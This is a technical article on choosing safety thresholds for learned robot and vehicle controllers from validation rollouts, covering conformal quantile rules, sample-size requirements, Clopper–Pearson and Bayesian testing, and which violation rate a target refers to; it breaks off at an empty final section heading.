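# Setting safety thresholds in learned controllers from validation data: quantile rules, target violation levels and conservatism

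## What a safety threshold does in a learned controller

A learned controller is a program that steers a robot, a vehicle or a simulated agent and learns at least part of its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Many learned controllers have a safety threshold, a number at which the controller switches to more cautious behaviour. A car may brake when the predicted gap to the next vehicle gets too small, and a robot arm may back away when a learned estimate of danger gets too large. Whoever sets the threshold has to make it strict enough to prevent accidents without making the machine brake or back away too often.

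A common way to set the safety threshold is to log a batch of trial runs, measure the controller's prediction error in each, and choose a threshold large enough to have covered most of those errors. The threshold is then a quantile of the logged errors. Much of the theory comes from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that use the past errors of any predictor to bound its next error.

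A controller's policy is the function that maps what the sensors measure (the state) to an action, such as a steering angle. Such policies are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A rollout is one logged run of a controller from a starting state to the end of the episode. A violation is an event that breaks a stated safety condition. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compares learning methods for simulated driving, records a violation at every step on which the car hits something or is off the road. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 40 steps has 40 violations by that count but only one if the engineer counts per rollout, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

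### The switching rule

A controller with a threshold compares it with some quantity, often a risk score, which is a learned or computed number that is higher when the situation looks more dangerous. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is likely to hit a wall under its current policy. A good risk score rises before the impact, while the robot still has time to do something else. When the score crosses the threshold, a fallback takes over. The fallback is a cautious action or policy, and it can be as simple as braking. It can also be a person. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) lists human handoff among the interventions that a reliable prediction of safety would make possible.

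Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, state the rule in a form that several later systems reuse. They train a task policy on reward alone, and a separate recovery policy, their fallback, to bring the risk score down. A further network, the safety critic, supplies the score. For a given action in a given state it estimates

risk score = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

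where c is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step, c₀ belongs to the present step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Their rollouts end at the first violation, so with γ = 1 the score is simply the probability of a violation at some point in the rest of the rollout. With a smaller γ, distant violations count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, a collision that is certain to happen 230 steps from now scores just under 0.1.

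At every step the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. Then:

- if the score is at or below the limit, the controller executes the proposed action;
- if the score is above the limit, the controller discards the proposal and executes an action from the recovery policy.

Because the test repeats at every step, control returns to the task policy as soon as its proposals score low enough again. Shithil and Liu (*SEVI*, 2026) apply the same kind of rule to a real robot arm learning to insert a USB plug. They trained its fallback policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. They also warn that control can switch back and forth between the two policies near the edge of failure, mostly early in training.

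The threshold determines only when the fallback starts. What happens next depends on the fallback, so it is easy to misjudge which of the two caused a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. In those cases, either the switch came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to prevent the violation in the time it had.

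### A limit on risk, or a margin on clearance

The rule above sets a limit on a risk score. Lowering the limit makes the controller more conservative, because the fallback then takes over at milder signs of danger. Conservatism here means the performance given up for safety, which can show up as lost reward, refused tasks or frequent interruptions by the fallback.

A limit that suits one task need not suit another. Shithil and Liu set theirs once, from 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts, and then left them alone. The risk limit came out at 0.44 for pulling the middle block from a stack, 0.61 for carrying a nut to a peg and 0.65 for the USB plug. A risk score of 0.5 is therefore enough to bring in the fallback on the block task, and not enough on the other two. (The controller has a second limit, on the critic's uncertainty about its risk estimate, and reaching either one triggers the fallback.)

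The other form of threshold is a margin that the controller subtracts from a predicted clearance, the room left before a violation. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) defines clearance, in one example, as the distance to another agent minus 0.5. The method was tested on a simulated self-driving car at an intersection full of pedestrians, with a neural network forecasting their movements. The planner may choose only paths whose predicted clearance is at least as large as the margin, which allows for error in the forecast. Raising this kind of threshold makes the controller more conservative.

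Subtracting a margin from the predicted clearance and switching at zero is equivalent to switching when the predicted clearance falls to the margin. A margin is therefore also a threshold, but on a score where higher values are safer. A higher threshold makes the controller more careful if the score is clearance and less careful if it is risk, so readers need to check which kind of score a threshold applies to.

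In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) subtract a margin from a learned safety value, which estimates how close to failure the system will come if the fallback takes over from a given state. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) use no separate fallback. At every moment, their controller computes the action closest to its nominal one among those that satisfy the safety condition even if the model of the motion is off by as much as the margin. In both designs, a larger margin is more conservative.

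### A car that brakes on a forecast

A simulated car is a simpler example than any of these systems. At each step, a neural network forecasts the car's clearance in metres one second later, where zero means contact. The car follows its task policy while the forecast minus a margin is above zero. Otherwise it brakes, which is its only fallback. With a margin of 1.2 m, a forecast of 3.0 m leaves 1.8 m, so the car drives on. A forecast of 1.1 m leaves −0.1 m, so it brakes.

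After a rollout, the log holds the forecast for each step and the clearance that the car really had a second later. Only overestimates are dangerous. If the forecast was 2.0 m and the real clearance turned out to be 2.6 m, the worst that can have happened is some needless braking. If the forecast was 2.0 m and the real clearance was 0.8 m, the network overestimated by 1.2 m, and with a little less room to begin with the car would have hit something. Each rollout gets one score, its largest overestimate:

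rollout score = largest value of (forecast − real clearance) over all steps, or zero if the forecast was never too high

The score uses the largest error in a rollout rather than the average because one bad step is enough to cause a collision. If a rollout's score is no larger than the margin, the real clearance was at least the forecast minus the margin at every step, so whenever the car drove on, it still had room a second later. The score follows Tabbara and colleagues in counting only overestimates of safety, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues in keeping only the largest model error in each rollout. A margin chosen this way protects against forecast errors, but not against the car sliding after it starts braking in time.

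### A quantile of ten numbers

Suppose that ten rollouts of the car gave these scores, in metres and in order of size:

0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90, 1.20, 2.00

The quantile at level q is the smallest number in the list that has at least a fraction q of the list at or below it. At level 0.5 that is the fifth number, 0.30 m, at level 0.8 the eighth, 0.90 m, and at level 0.9 the ninth, 1.20 m. A fractional position is rounded up, so at level 0.95, where the position is 9.5, the quantile is the tenth number, 2.00 m. Statistical software often interpolates between neighbours instead, and a common default would give 1.28 m at level 0.9. Work on safety thresholds usually uses a recorded value, as Lindemann and colleagues do when they sort their forecast errors and take the pth smallest.

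A margin of 1.20 m would have been enough for the car in nine of the ten logged rollouts. In the tenth, the overestimate was 2.00 m. Covering that rollout would require another 0.80 m of margin at every step of every future rollout, because of a single run. Safety thresholds lie at the upper end of lists like this one, where the logged values are few and far apart.

### Training, calibration, validation and test rollouts

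The ten scores are useful only if they show how the forecast behaves on roads that are new to it. Engineers therefore split their rollouts into separate sets and use each set for one purpose.

- Training rollouts are for fitting the neural network that makes the forecast. The fitting process pulls the network's errors on these rollouts down, so they are a poor guide to its errors elsewhere.
- Calibration rollouts are for computing the threshold. The ten scores above would come from these.
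- Validation rollouts are for choosing between settings, for instance between quantile levels of 0.8 and 0.9, or between two forecasting networks. The winner's result on this set flatters it, since it may have won partly by luck on these particular rollouts.
- Test rollouts are for one measurement at the end, after all the choices. They lose their value as soon as somebody goes back and changes the controller because of the result.

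Each rollout has to stay whole when the data is split, because neighbouring steps of the same rollout are nearly identical. Tabbara and colleagues go further and keep only one random state from each calibration rollout, collecting 10,000 states this way.

Papers name these data sets differently. Mao and colleagues, who predict from camera images whether a simulated racing car will stay on its track, use four sets, with 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 for each of the others. They tune settings on what they call calibration data and take their statistical guarantee from what they call validation data, the reverse of how the list above uses those two names. Shithil and Liu also used their 100 "validation rollouts" as a calibration set. The size of these data sets helps explain why so much of the evidence in this field comes from simulators. Mao and colleagues chose simulated systems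 partly because a study of safety prediction needs many violations, which real-world recordings rarely contain.

### Thresholds set by hand

The switching rule works with any threshold, and experimenters have often chosen it directly. Luo and colleagues describe the risk limit as a user-specified setting for how much risk the agent may take. Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 0.1 for four of the five methods in their toolkit and 0.02 for the fifth. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned their limit, along with the discount factor, to get the best ratio of task successes to violations, which doesn't fix in advance how many violations are acceptable.

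Tabbara and colleagues observe that controllers that rely on learned safety values typically switch at a positive threshold that the user picks "without formal guidance". Margins estimated from data are not necessarily better. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, such estimates are often rules of thumb that underestimate the model's true error, and a margin that is too small can put the system back in danger.

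A hand-set limit may work well in practice, but it isn't tied to a violation rate. Nobody can tell from the value 0.1 alone whether one rollout in ten will end in a collision or one in a thousand. With a quantile rule, the engineer first chooses a tolerated rate, such as one rollout in ten with an overestimate beyond the margin, and then calculates the margin from the logged scores. For the ten rollouts above, the margin is 1.20 m, before any correction for the small sample size.

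## The quantile rule and the number of rollouts it needs

The 1.20 m margin covered nine of the ten logged rollouts, but on average it will cover only about 82% of new ones. A short log usually misses the largest possible forecast errors, so its upper quantiles tend to be too low. Split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data, corrects for this by taking a slightly higher position in the sorted list.

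### The rule and its proof

The engineer chooses a target violation level α, computes one score for each of the n calibration rollouts and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The rule limits exceedances, which are new rollouts whose score is above the threshold. For the car, an exceedance is a rollout in which the forecast was at some step too high by more than the margin.

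For the ten rollouts and α = 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 9.9, so k is 10 and the margin rises from 1.20 m to 2.00 m. With 100 rollouts and α = 5%, the same expression is 95.95, so the engineer takes the 96th smallest score instead of the 95th.

The proof only needs the ranks of the scores. Put the new rollout's score together with the 100 logged ones and sort all 101. If the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. It is above the 96th smallest logged score only if it lands in one of the last five places, and the probability of that is 5/101, or 4.95%. In general,

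probability of an exceedance = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). If some scores are equal, the probability can only be lower. The uncorrected choice, the 95th score, leaves six places above it. Its expected coverage (the share of new rollouts at or below the threshold) is 95/101, or 94.06%, which misses the target by almost a percentage point.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) also gives an upper bound. If no two scores are equal, expected coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is about 96% for the 100 rollouts, so the rule exceeds its target only slightly on average. The rule works with any forecast, however bad, because a bad forecast produces large scores and therefore a large margin. It does require exchangeability, which can fail when the new margin changes how the car drives.

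### An average over calibration sets

Another 100 rollouts would give a different 96th score, and so a different margin. Some margins set this way would be too small and others needlessly large, and the 4.95% is an average over all of them. But an engineer normally calibrates once and uses the same margin for thousands of rollouts, so it is more useful to know how good that particular margin is.

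There is an exact answer if the rollouts are independent and the scores continuous. The true coverage of the threshold then varies from one calibration set to the next according to

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The beta distributions are a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If we replace each score by its percentile among all the rollouts the car could produce, the percentiles of independent rollouts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the kth smallest of n such percentiles has exactly this beta distribution. That kth smallest percentile is the threshold's true coverage. The distribution of the coverage therefore does not depend on the distribution of the original scores, which can remain unknown.

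For the car this is Beta(96, 5). Its mean is 96/101, which is the average guarantee, and its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the average guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration set is unlucky.

The size of that tail comes from a simple count. Let the true limit be the score that exactly 5% of all possible rollouts exceed. The engineer's margin is below the true limit if at most four of the 100 logged scores are above it. Each logged score has a 5% chance of being above it, so the number above follows a binomial distribution, and

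probability of at most 4 in 100 = 0.436

About 44% of calibration sets therefore give a margin with a true exceedance rate above 5%. One set in twenty gives a rate above 8.9%. (The car's scores can tie at zero, when the forecast was never too high. Hulsman proves that ties can only shift the distribution towards better coverage.)

Tabbara and colleagues use the same rule to set the margin on their learned safety value, and they warn that coverage for a given calibration set can be below the target. The problem is small with their 10,000 calibration states, since the standard deviation of coverage would be 0.2 percentage points at a 5% violation target.

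Testing the margin on fresh rollouts adds more variation, because the test set is also finite. The measured coverage then follows a beta-binomial distribution, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains, and the extra spread becomes negligible only with about a million test cases. If the car's engineer calibrates on 100 rollouts and tests on another 100, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 3.0 percentage points, so eight exceedances would be no reason to suspect a bug.

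### Confidence in the threshold actually computed

An engineer who doesn't want to accept a 44% chance of missing the target can take a higher position in the list. The guarantee for the set in hand has two parameters. With confidence 1 − δ, the threshold that the engineer has computed has a true exceedance rate of at most α. The count above shows how to get it: take the smallest k for which

probability of at most n − k exceedances in n trials, each with probability α, ≤ δ

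For 100 rollouts and α = 5%, the candidates are:

| Position k | Average exceedance rate | Calibration sets with a true rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5.9% | 62% |
| 96 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 97 | 4.0% | 26% |
| 98 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 99 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

For 95% confidence, k = 99, which is the second-largest error in the log. The engineer wanted at most 5% violations but has to use a margin that allows only 2% on average. This gap comes from having only 100 rollouts, and it shrinks as the log grows. With 1,000 rollouts, the average guarantee uses the 951st-smallest error and the stricter rule uses the 962nd, which allows 3.9% violations on average.

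Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction satisfies this binomial condition. He also gave a simpler formula, in which the true rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The simpler formula is loose. With 999 calibration rollouts, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the true violation rate, compared with 6.2% from the exact binomial calculation. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) derives a sharper formula, whose main error term is proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n) and so shrinks with α. This formula gives 7.1% in the same case, even though Duchi applies it to the uncorrected quantile.

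An engineer setting one margin doesn't need either formula, since a computer can evaluate the binomial probability immediately. Duchi's methods are more useful for thresholds that vary with the situation, such as a larger margin in rain, where no exact law is available. His error bound for such a threshold grows as the situation gets rarer, because fewer calibration rollouts are relevant to it.

All of this assumes that the engineer fixed k before looking at the scores. An engineer who compares many thresholds on the same rollouts and keeps the best one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. The separate calibration set also matters. Full conformal prediction uses the same data for fitting and calibration, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Bian and Barber with proving that it cannot have a guarantee of this kind.

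A margin that meets its target overall can still do badly in some situations. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate overall that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. For the car, the groups might be wet and dry roads. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) works out how uneven coverage can get if nothing is known about the data. With a 5% target, its general worst-case bound guarantees only that coverage is at least 50% in at least 90% of situations. Colombo derives tighter bounds for predictors whose coverage varies less. Vovk shows that guaranteeing 95% coverage in every situation isn't feasible when situations vary continuously, because the method would have to make infinitely wide predictions most of the time.

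### The smallest usable calibration set

The position k has to exist in the list, so it can't be larger than n. For the average guarantee this means (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For the guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, the most cautious choice available is the largest score. It is too low only if all n rollouts happened to stay below the true limit, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ gives

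n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Target α | Rollouts for an average guarantee | Rollouts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

For small α, the right-hand column is close to 3/α. Neither formula depends on the quality of the forecast. A better forecast produces smaller scores and so a smaller margin, but it needs just as many rollouts to support the same claim.

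A threshold based on these minimum numbers of rollouts is unreliable. With 19 rollouts, the margin is the largest error in the log. Its exceedance rate averages 5%, but the true rate is above 5% for about 38% of such sets and above 10% for roughly one in seven.

With fewer rollouts than the minimum, the position comes out as n + 1, one past the end of the list. Vovk's appendix treats the value there as infinity. The car would then need an infinite forecast clearance to drive on, so it would never release the brakes. This is correct, because after ten rollouts a new score has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest so far, and the log doesn't show how much larger it could be. No finite margin computed from ten rollouts can therefore guarantee a rate below 9.1% for every possible distribution of errors. If a program replaces the missing 11th value with the 10th without warning, the car gets a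 usable margin of 2.00 m, but the guarantee labelled 5% is actually 9.1%.

The table shows that bounding the rate of rare disasters takes a discouraging number of rollouts. Suppose each of the car's rollouts lasts five minutes. It takes 2,995 rollouts, or about 250 hours of driving, to show with 95% confidence that no more than one rollout in a thousand exceeds the margin. For one in a million, it takes about three million rollouts, or 28 years of continuous driving. All the rollouts must come from the version of the car that will be deployed, and from conditions like those it will meet.

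Running a few hundred rollouts on a physical robot is a lot of work. Shithil and Liu's calibration set had 100, which is too few for the quantile rule to support an average target below about 1%, or a 95%-confidence target below about 3%. Ten thousand simulated rollouts would lower these limits to 0.01% and 0.03%, but only for conditions like those in the simulator.

A margin for rare events is also estimated from very little data. At the minimum sample size it equals the score of a single rollout, and at three times that size it typically depends on the worst two or three. The guarantee on the exceedance rate still holds, but it does not limit how large an exceedance can be, and an overestimate of 2.1 m counts the same as one of 20 m.

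### Tolerance limits since 1941

The statistics behind the rule are much older than learned controllers. In 1941 Samuel Wilks published a paper on the sample sizes needed to set tolerance limits, which are limits meant to contain a stated share of a population. He took the limits from the sorted sample, as the quantile rule does, and showed that for continuous data the distribution of the share they contain doesn't depend on the population. According to Hulsman's history of the subject, Abraham Wald extended the method to several variables in 1943 and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. Later work dropped the requirement that the data be continuous.

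Statisticians distinguished early on between limits that contain a given share on average and limits that contain it with a stated confidence. The first kind gives the average guarantee, and the second gives the guarantee for the set in hand. Vovk explains in an appendix that split conformal prediction applies Wilks's limits to the scores of a predictor that has already been trained. Using scores extends the method to objects that have no natural order, such as camera images and trajectories, because the errors of a forecast about them can be sorted by size.

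Hulsman shows that any threshold with an exceedance rate of at most α at confidence 1 − δ also has an average guarantee at level α + δ − αδ, which is 9.75% when α and δ are both 5%. The quantile rule has a much tighter average guarantee. For example, the 99th of 100 scores, chosen for 95% confidence that the exceedance rate is at most 5%, has an average guarantee of 2/101, or just under 2%.

### Counting failures with the Clopper–Pearson interval

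The quantile rule doesn't give the rate of collisions, which also depends on the brakes, the road and the other drivers. To estimate that rate, the engineer can freeze the whole controller, margin included, run it n more times and count the rollouts x that end in a collision. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, turns such a count into limits on the true rate. Its upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is the largest rate p for which

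probability of at most x failures in n trials, each with probability p, ≥ δ

With no failures in n rollouts, the upper limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 59 rollouts without a failure give an upper limit just under 5%, which matches the 59 in the table. Four failures in 100 rollouts give 8.9%. This is the same as the earlier figure for taking the 96th of 100 scores, where one calibration set in twenty has an exceedance rate above 8.9%.

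The results match because the 96th score leaves four scores above it and the same binomial formula applies to both problems. Vovk compares the two in a remark. In the quantile rule, the engineer decides in advance how many rollouts may lie above the threshold and uses the data to set it, whereas a held-out count uses the data to find how many rollouts meet a definition of failure chosen in advance.

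The two are easy to confuse. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025), Coppola and Mazo (Coppola and Espinosa in the conference listing) argue that three 2024 papers confused them when using the conformal guarantee to certify a controller's safety. The papers are by Chilakamarri and colleagues, Lin and Bansal, and Vincent and colleagues. Coppola and Mazo object that the conformal guarantee is about whether the prediction contains the next score. A prediction that allows every outcome always contains it, and so counts as a success.

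They illustrate this with two calibration runs, each scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a threshold equal to the smaller score. By the theorem, for any level E, at least a fraction E² of such pairs gives a threshold that covers at least a share 1 − E of new runs. Suppose E = 80% and the controller violates the safety condition in 90% of runs. In 81% of pairs both runs are violations, so the threshold is 1 and covers everything. In the other 19% the threshold is 0 and covers only the safe runs, which are 10% of all runs instead of the required 20%. The theorem holds because 81% is more than the guaranteed 64%. But an engineer who sees one safe run and one violation, and so gets a threshold of 0, might conclude with 64% confidence that the violation rate is at most 80%. For this controller, that conclusion is false every time the threshold is 0.

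Coppola and Mazo are right that the theorem gives no information about the violation rate for a particular log. Their example is a weaker objection to a claim that the engineer plans in advance. Suppose she decides to state "at most 5%" if all 59 rollouts are clean, and to state nothing otherwise. If the true rate is above 5%, all 59 will be clean less than 5% of the time, so she will rarely make a false statement. This is a valid if crude confidence procedure, and for a clean log it agrees with Clopper–Pearson. The confidence applies to the procedure as a whole, including the times when she states nothing.

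The conformal theorem requires the error level to be fixed before anyone sees the calibration data, but Coppola and Mazo say Lin and Bansal set it afterwards. Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit on the failure rate for every possible number of failures, so the engineer can look up the limit after seeing the result. It is the better tool for bounding a failure rate and is no harder to compute.

### Ten landings out of ten, or two hundred out of two hundred

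A controller that lands safely in 10 of 10 simulated attempts has the same success rate as one that lands safely in 200 of 200, but there is less evidence that it is safe. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use this contrast to argue against approving controllers on success rate alone. Using Clopper–Pearson limits at 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 26% after ten safe landings, but only 1.5% after two hundred.

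Jiang and Yang use a Bayesian rule instead. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate before any testing, and updates it after each landing. Their prior treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S safe landings and F failures, the updated distribution is

success rate ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The test computes the probability that the controller's true success rate is at least 95%. The controller is approved if that probability reaches 95% and rejected if it falls to 5%. Otherwise, testing continues. No decision is allowed before 30 landings, and testing ends at 100. Ten successful landings out of ten give a probability of only 43%, and 200 out of 200 give 99.997%.

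With this prior, the Bayesian calculation is almost the same as the older ones. Approval requires 58 landings without a failure, compared with 59 under Wilks's method, because a uniform prior acts like one extra trial. With one failure, approval requires 92 landings in total, and with two, 100 landings are not enough.

The test of the rule used a simplified two-dimensional lander. A landing counted as safe only if it met limits on position, speed and pitch and both legs touched down. The controllers were twelve snapshots taken during training with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. Two had success rates above 95%. One, the last PPO snapshot, had a reported rate of 95.7%, but its probability of meeting the requirement was only 0.573, so the rule neither approved nor rejected it. The other, a SAC snapshot with a 99% success rate, had a probability of 0.9645 and passed.

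The formula gives 0.573 for 96 safe landings and 4 failures. This leaves a 43% probability that the true failure rate is above 5%, almost the same as the 44% for the car's 96th score, because both calculations start from four bad rollouts in 100.

Jiang and Yang report that the SAC snapshot was approved at its 74th landing, which doesn't fit their stated rule. Under their prior and thresholds, a snapshot can be approved only at the 58th landing, if none has failed, or at the 92nd, if exactly one has.

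The Bayesian probability also differs from the confidence level in the quantile rule because it describes belief about one controller, given the prior and the data. It doesn't guarantee that the Bayesian rule will wrongly approve at most 5% of inadequate controllers, and checking after every landing gives a bad controller more chances to pass. A controller with a failure rate just above 5% would pass about 8% of the time within 100 landings, compared with just under 5% for a single test of 59 landings. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they haven't measured how often their rule approves inadequate controllers.

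Like Clopper–Pearson, their rule is for testing a finished controller and can't be used to set its threshold. An engineer could use both kinds of method, setting the margin from one batch of rollouts and then testing the complete car on another. With a 5% target and 95% confidence for each step, this takes at least 59 rollouts to set the margin and at least 59 more, all free of collisions, to test the car.

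## What the target violation level is a percentage of

A target violation level of 5% can be a percentage of all rollouts, of unsafe rollouts, of safe rollouts, or of individual time steps. For the same controller and threshold, these rates can differ by a factor of twenty or more, so the target means little unless the engineer specifies which one it refers to.

### Four rates from the same 1,000 rollouts

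Suppose an engineer logs 1,000 rollouts with the fallback switched off, to see how each one ends without it. Fifty end in a violation. She then tries a threshold on the logged risk scores, and it flags 40 of those 50 rollouts and 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

At least four rates can be read off this table:

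- missed failures, as a share of all failures: 10 of 50, or 20%
- false alarms, as a share of all safe rollouts: 95 of 950, or 10%
- failures among the unflagged rollouts: 10 of 865, or 1.16%
- unflagged failures among all rollouts: 10 of 1,000, or 1%

A 5% target has very different consequences depending on what it is a percentage of. If it limits the share of failures that go unflagged, the alarm will trigger far too easily, since it may miss at most two of the 50 failures. If it limits the share of safe rollouts that are flagged, the alarm will trigger too rarely, since it may flag at most 47 of them. If it limits unflagged failures as a share of all rollouts, the engineer can switch the alarm off and still meet the target, because only 5% of rollouts fail without it.

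The rates also change differently when conditions change. If the same controller moves to harder roads where 20% of rollouts fail, and the risk score separates safe rollouts from failures as well as before, the threshold still misses 20% of failures and still flags 10% of safe rollouts. But unflagged failures rise from 1% to 4% of all rollouts, and from 1.16% to 5.3% of unflagged rollouts.

### Where the scores come from

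The quantile rule limits how often new scores from the same population exceed the threshold, so the choice of population determines which rate the engineer controls.

For the braking car, the scores are forecast errors from all rollouts, good and bad. The target therefore limits the share of all rollouts in which the car drives on and has no room left a second later, which is the last rate in the list above. It doesn't limit the failure rate among rollouts in which the car never brakes. If the car brakes in 80% of rollouts, a 5% target would still allow a quarter of the others to fail.

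Alarms for unfamiliar situations use ordinary data instead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, work with robots that plan using a world model, a neural network that predicts in compressed form what the cameras will show after an action. The model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into an obstacle that wasn't in the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. To catch such errors, the researchers train five or ten small networks to predict the next state and use the disagreement between them as a risk score. Their safety filter, which overrides the robot's normal policy when needed, treats any step with a score above a threshold as a failure that the robot must avoid.

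They have no recordings of situations the robot has never met, so they compute the threshold from held-out rollouts of familiar situations, using two quantiles. Within each rollout, they find the level that 95% of the disagreement scores stay below. Then they sort these levels across rollouts and apply the quantile rule with α = 5%. They used 500 calibration rollouts for a simulated car and 100 for a simulated arm pulling a block from a stack. For a real arm playing Jenga they had only 30, so they allowed 10% of scores instead of 5% above the level in each rollout and set α to 10%, which makes the threshold the 28th smallest of the 30 levels. In a new rollout of familiar Jenga situations, the filter then has at least a 90% probability of flagging no more than 10% of the steps. The guarantee doesn't limit how many steps it flags in the remaining rollouts, so on average it could flag up to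 19% of familiar steps.

These percentages limit false alarms but not missed hazards. A stricter target raises the threshold, which makes the alarm less sensitive. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold for the simulated car 0.3 above its calibrated value, the share of unsafe states that the filter detected fell from 95% to 43%.

Familiar data isn't necessarily safe. The Jenga recordings used to train the world model included 90 failures among 720 rollouts. A collapse that resembles these may produce little disagreement, so a separate failure classifier has to detect it. In the block task, where the threshold had a 5% target, 20% of the 1,000 test rollouts still ended in failure, compared with 41% without a filter. This doesn't conflict with the 5% target, which isn't a failure rate. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar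 steps, not the safety of the whole system.

They go too far, though, in concluding that any step above the threshold can be "reliably classified" as unfamiliar because such scores are rare in familiar data. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common unfamiliar steps are. If 1% of steps are unfamiliar and the alarm catches all of them but also flags 5% of familiar steps, 83% of its alarms are false.

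### Calibrating on known failures

To limit missed failures, the engineer has to take the quantile over failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a system that warns drivers when another car is about to get too close. For each recorded situation that turned out to be dangerous, they take the distance a forecasting model had predicted. They set a threshold at or above nearly all of these distances, and the system warns whenever a new predicted distance is at or below it. If new dangerous situations are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the system misses at most a fraction α of them.

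The number of rollouts needed is now a number of failures. A 5% target needs at least 19, and Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 to keep false alarms low. A warning system that has too few must warn almost all the time. They prove that if such a system uses only the rank order of the scores, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (m + 1)α

where m is the number of recorded failures. With nine failures and a 5% target, at least half of all safe situations would trigger a warning. Even with plenty of failures, the method puts no upper limit on false alarms. How many there are depends on how well the score separates dangerous situations from safe ones.

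Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get their failures from a person who watches a robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe. The robot then gives an alert when its state is too similar to one of the states in which the person stopped it. Feldman and colleagues also show how to convert missed failures into a share of all rollouts:

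unflagged failures among all rollouts ≤ α × failure rate without the alarm

For the 1,000 rollouts above, the limit is 20% × 5% = 1% of all rollouts. In one of their simulations, a drone flew among obstacles that its planner didn't know about and crashed in 52% of the recorded flights. With 25 crashes and α = 20%, the limit is 20% × 52% = 10.4% of all flights. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision.

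The conversion also works backwards. An engineer who wants at most 1% of all rollouts to fail without warning, and whose controller fails in 5% of them, can set α to 20%. A 20% target needs only four failures, but at a 5% failure rate it takes about 80 rollouts to collect them. A quantile over all rollouts would need 99 for a 1% target. In general, both approaches need a number of rollouts close to one divided by the target for all rollouts. Calibrating on failures saves data mainly when the engineer already has a store of them or can easily produce them in a simulator.

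A system could also meet its target with warnings that come too late for the fallback to act. In the proof by Feldman and colleagues, an alert counts as a success even if it comes only in the state where the person would have stopped the robot. To prevent this, they suggest that the person stop the robot early or mark a state from several steps before the failure.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also calibrates on failures. A robot arm must tilt an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, without spilling any. A world model that relied on camera images alone gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that did cause a spill, since the images didn't show whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues set the threshold using only rollouts with a spill, so that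 an action sequence that causes a spill has at most an α chance of being accepted. With such a poor predictor, the threshold has to be far below 0.2, and the robot will refuse to tilt many empty bottles. They report that the safer robot was more conservative. A similar filter calibrated on ordinary data would have kept false alarms low but accepted most of the action sequences that cause a spill.

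### Per step, per rollout and in the long run

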